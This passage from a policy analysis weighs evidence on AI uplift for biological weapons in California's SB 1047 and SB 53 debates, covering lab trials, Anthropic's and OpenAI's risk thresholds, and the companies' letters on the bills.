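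Rodriguez and colleagues have nonetheless weakened the argument that a null result from 2025 will hold for later models. The failures came at least partly from wrong answers to a design problem, a kind of error that successive models have tended to correct. Better models would have changed little if poor manual skill had been the only cause.

### What the trials add to the Californian dispute

None of this evidence was available to the legislature. Active Site's participants finished their last session on 22 August 2025, three weeks before the final votes on SB 53, but the results weren't published until February 2026. The trials can be used to test what each side said, but not to show that anyone in Sacramento ignored their results.

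Opponents of the bills can fairly point out that the largest public trial of practical work found no significant benefit from models that outscored virologists on written tests, even with the models' safety classifiers off. This supports the coalition's description of the danger as theoretical better than the absence of attacks did, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. It also suggests that the models did not provide what SB 53 calls "expert-level assistance", since an expert helping a novice would presumably have been more useful than YouTube and would not have kept recommending the wrong materials.

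Opponents can't fairly cite the trial as proof that models are useless to an attacker. The team warned against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of general chatbot training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture for one to examine. The trial included no one with some laboratory experience, who would be better at spotting a wrong answer.

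Olvera described the trial as finding no meaningful improvement in "end-to-end workflows", but participants did the tasks separately and were given a laboratory, materials and some of the intermediate products. Finishing the core sequence was therefore much easier than making a weapon. The trial also left out acquisition, the stage where Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the controls.

Supporters can claim that models now give novices a large advantage on written biology problems, and that some novices can do laboratory work that many people thought required a mentor. They can add that later models less often make the kinds of errors that models made in 2025. Wiener's argument from warning signs now has much better evidence than it did in 2024. But supporters cannot claim that a public trial has shown that models increase the number of novices who complete the practical work, because in the one large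 trial that counted completions, 4 novices finished with models and 5 without.

A positive laboratory result would not by itself show how much AI raises biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw the actual results and one another's forecasts.

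## Whether developers' own risk claims count as evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models that Active Site's novices used, in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It added them because its own tests had not ruled out that the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with one of its products that July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, but supporters of SB 53 relied more on developers' statements about their models than on any controlled study.

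### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has a written policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The threshold at issue in May 2025 concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a CBRN weapon. A model that reaches it must have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include safety classifiers and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic explained in announcing the decision that the policy also requires these safeguards if the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

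One of the tests behind the decision resembled the RAND and OpenAI experiments. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a rubric. Anthropic has said it compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative, which makes this a test of marginal risk.

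The control group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for people with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. Anthropic reported these gains as ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 to the control group's average. Every participant still made critical errors.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more meant significant additional risk. Opus 4 was just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the threshold. That was reasonable with groups this small. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5%, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have been enough to bring the average down to that.

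Anthropic reported both averages with a range of ±13 points but did not explain what the range means. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.6, and both intervals include 2.8.

The control group scored 25%, so the upper limit of five times its score was 125%, as Epoch AI pointed out in its June 2025 review of companies' biological tests. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also exceed 100% if it means a difference in scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. If scores stop at 100%, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 but could not have shown that it had passed the upper limit.

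Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Under 50% rules out the threshold, over 80% rules it in | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' 22.1% | Above it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 |
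| Published test of laboratory skills | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming by Deloitte | None fixed in advance | More risk at some stages, critical errors remaining |

Anthropic evidently did not apply these limits mechanically. Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded the limit on the virology test without receiving ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 after it scored in the middle zone on both long tasks, where the rules called for further evaluation. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one task but fell well short on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Anthropic made its decision by judging all the results together, and someone else could have defended a different one.

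### "Cannot rule out", "treated as reached" and "shown"

A developer has ruled out that a model crosses a risk threshold if the whole range of plausible results lies below the threshold, and has shown that the model crosses it if the whole range lies above. If the range includes the threshold, the developer cannot rule out that the model crosses it. This describes what the developer knows, and it could be true of a harmless model that was poorly tested. A company can also decide to treat a threshold as reached and apply the safeguards without having shown that the model crosses it.

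When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

Still, Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 carried some information, because the company had reached the opposite conclusion about its previous model. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 1.53, and three months later Opus 4's was 2.53. Legislators in 2024 had no trend measured the same way on successive models. This trend is short, though, and comes from a task close to the planning and acquisition stages. It is also based on a few small groups, so it could easily exaggerate the rise.

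### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its most important level for biology is "High", which a model reaches if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, the company said it expected upcoming models to reach High. It also said that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and could not definitively predict real-world misuse. Its best model at the time, o3, was below High.

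There is good reason to take OpenAI's forecast seriously, because it came from people who could see models that outsiders could not. But OpenAI would also judge whether the forecast came true, using its own definition. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the forecast alongside Anthropic's decision and presented both as examples of companies warning of models "reaching new levels of potentially harmful capability". That wording is stronger than Anthropic's, which said only that the company could not exclude the possibility.

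On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code, and treated it as High. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

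In the published tests, the latest improvement was small. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions. It did better than any of them on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. Eight SecureBio staff members tried the model without its safeguards and found it roughly as good as o3, except on tasks that depend on searching many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

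OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the model's wrong details could set even semi-experienced people back by months, though the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI's threshold was about novices, but the experts' clearest finding was about people with more training, whom OpenAI's safeguards covered separately.

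Press accounts varied in how much of the uncertainty they reported. Fortune (2025) wrote that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), left out the uncertainty, although the article said the model "might" raise the risk.

### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used nearly the same wording in August 2025, including about the lack of definitive evidence. In 2026 OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised for the life sciences, as High. The rating has become less informative with repetition. In July 2025 it reflected a change in OpenAI's judgement, but a new High rating in 2026 shows only that the judgement has stayed the same, so readers have to look at the test scores to see whether the latest model is more dangerous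 than the last.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and treats only CB-1 as reached. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In 2025 Anthropic had thought Opus 4 unlikely to give experts substantial help with novel threats. The 2026 statement goes beyond "cannot rule out" because it affirms that a model can give significant help, though to well-resourced attackers and not the novices discussed in the California debate.

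Anthropic has also continued its uplift trials. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, reports a virology trial in which the control group scored 27% and people with the model scored as much as 68%. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio of the two scores is about 2.5, very close to what Anthropic reported for Opus 4 a year earlier, but this does not mean that the models stopped improving, because the two trials may have used different tasks and rubrics. The fall in critical failures is probably the more useful result, since a single such failure could stop a real attempt, though plans that average more than four are still far from workable.

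The distinction between known and novel weapons also helps in judging a 2025 claim by the Assembly committee's staff that a frontier model could guide a user in making a previously unknown pathogen. Almost a year later, Anthropic did not consider a much newer model to have reached its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold may require more than the staff had in mind, but they described an ability as already existing when Anthropic was still watching for it.

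### How the claims reached Sacramento

Developers' risk claims changed as people in the SB 53 debate repeated them. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" became part of the working group's statement that evidence of risks from novices had grown. Wiener's office then quoted that statement in a press release as proof that leading companies acknowledged increasing risks. This was true of the companies' general attitude, but Anthropic had acknowledged only a possibility. A senator who read just the press release would not have known that the trial result was within the range Anthropic called acceptable.

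OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High became public the day after the bill's first Assembly hearing and eight weeks before the final votes. It was arguably the most relevant new statement by a developer that summer, but the Assembly staff's September analysis still used the 2023 classroom exercise as its evidence on biological weapons.

No developer had claimed to have shown that a model enabled a novice to make a biological weapon. The companies described the risk more cautiously than the people who quoted them did.

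### What outsiders could check

Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers and found very uneven disclosure. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, more than any other company, and described each in more detail. OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything about biological testing. A company's lack of warning may therefore mean only that it has not tested for the risk. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, failing to settle whether a model poses that risk is enough to trigger safeguards.

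The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one human uplift trial for Anthropic, on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and none for six other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such trials compare people working with and without a model. The table seems to count only trials of recent models, since it omits OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 and Meta's trial of Llama 3. Even so, it suggests that few of the companies' claims in mid-2025 rested on such trials.

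Epoch AI also objected that the companies explained too little for anyone to interpret their results. Anthropic did not publish its rubric, and Epoch AI could not tell where the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan would help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why a company would leave out the range of possible scores or what "±13%" means. Anthropic said it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. It also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

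Safeguards are also hard to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about that product's evaluations, said that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

The best check on Anthropic's trial comes from later independent research. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with much the same generation of models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems, measured as an odds ratio, than novices with only the internet. Their tasks were harder and the internet-only group scored far lower, so the figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 2.5. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented or greatly inflated a gain on written work. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no significant uplift in studies with an internet baseline. That is no longer true of written tasks, but it is true of the one large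 laboratory trial, in which novices with models, including Opus 4, were no more likely to complete the core sequence. Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 therefore holds up quite well for planning, but nobody has confirmed that the gain in planning leads to practical success.

Epoch AI reached a similar view before either trial had reported results. It concluded that the existing evaluations made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence for it. It also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. These conclusions are consistent because justifying a precaution takes less evidence than establishing that the risk is real. They would also be consistent with a law that asks for precautions, but not with a preamble that states that models can enable amateurs to develop such weapons.

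### What the companies stood to gain or lose

Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, because they can test unreleased versions without safeguards and see how the results change during training. A claim is also easier to believe when it disadvantages the company making it. Anthropic reported that its new classifiers used moderately more computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions, and it accepted those drawbacks for a model that had scored below Anthropic's own limit of 2.8.

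Epoch AI worried mostly about companies' incentive to understate risks. A company that underreports a danger, or tests for it half-heartedly, avoids the expense of safeguards and delays. If that is the usual incentive, a company's warning deserves more weight than its reassurance.

However, a warning can also benefit the company that issues it. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, praised OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent as an "industry-leading approach", and the first reason it gave was that OpenAI had rated the model High without definitive evidence. Warnings also make a product sound powerful and can lead to rules that the company already meets and its rivals do not. OpenAI ended its June post by telling readers that biosecurity would become a good market for founders and investors. None of this shows that the warnings were insincere, and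 for a legislator the motive matters less than whether the company released enough for others to test the claim.

A single motive is unlikely to explain all of developers' risk claims. In January 2024 OpenAI described the gains from GPT-4 as "at most a mild uplift", though its data allowed a more worrying reading. In July 2025 it applied a risk rating that its published evidence did not strictly require. The change may reflect better models, a new view of the risk, or a different judgment about what regulators and customers wanted to hear.

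SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that declares it has reached a threshold is legally bound to apply the corresponding safeguards. This makes the declaration more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making one or to write vaguer thresholds. The law's penalties are small for such firms, so both effects may be slight.

### The letters on SB 1047

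OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes. They had similar models and had done similar work with outside biologists, but came to different conclusions about the bill.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener in a letter that CBRN risks had national security implications "best managed by the federal government", which had the technical expertise, and that states competing for the same scarce experts would weaken the national effort. He thought states could deal with matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. He endorsed Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California, but did not repeat her complaint about "little scientific evidence" or mention the experiment OpenAI had published in January, which would have given that complaint some support. Throughout the letter, he treated CBRN harm as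 a serious subject for government.

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", that the company had repeatedly promised to run the safety tests the bill required, and that Congress was unlikely to act. The first point is a little unfair, because OpenAI had objected specifically to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. The second is stronger, because if OpenAI believed the tests were worth running, its objection was to who could make it run them. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's opposition. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat that companies would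 leave a "tired argument".

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to a new state agency that would issue prescriptive guidance backed by penalties before any harm had occurred. By August, amendments had removed the agency and narrowed those powers, and Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic again called the danger "real and serious". It changed its position because the enforcement provisions had changed, and nothing in the letter suggests new evidence about biology.

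Amodei wrote in the letter that work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse in perhaps "as little as 1-3 years", meaning between August 2025 and August 2027. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he had put the danger in biology between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so the early end had hardly moved and the late end had slipped by about a year. He gave Newsom no data to check the trend, and conceded that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" companies' safety plans or test results.

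Anthropic partly agreed with OpenAI on the federal question. It said that national security risks might in theory be best handled in Washington, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies had comparable private information and took opposite sides, though neither disputed the risk, so a legislator could learn little about biological weapons from a company's position on a bill.

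Amodei also listed three things he considered essential in any law: transparency about safety practices, incentives strong enough to make those practices work, and as little collateral damage as possible. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish weak plans and face only public disapproval. A year later, Anthropic supported SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law and whose modest penalties go only a short way towards the strong incentives Amodei had called for.

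Another complaint in the letter was that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its safety test results. SB 53 addresses this by banning materially false statements. Readers therefore have somewhat more reason to believe an unqualified claim in a 2026 system card, such as Anthropic's judgement on CB-2, than a similar claim from 2024. The ban does not help them assess claims that rely on an undefined margin of error or an unpublished rubric.
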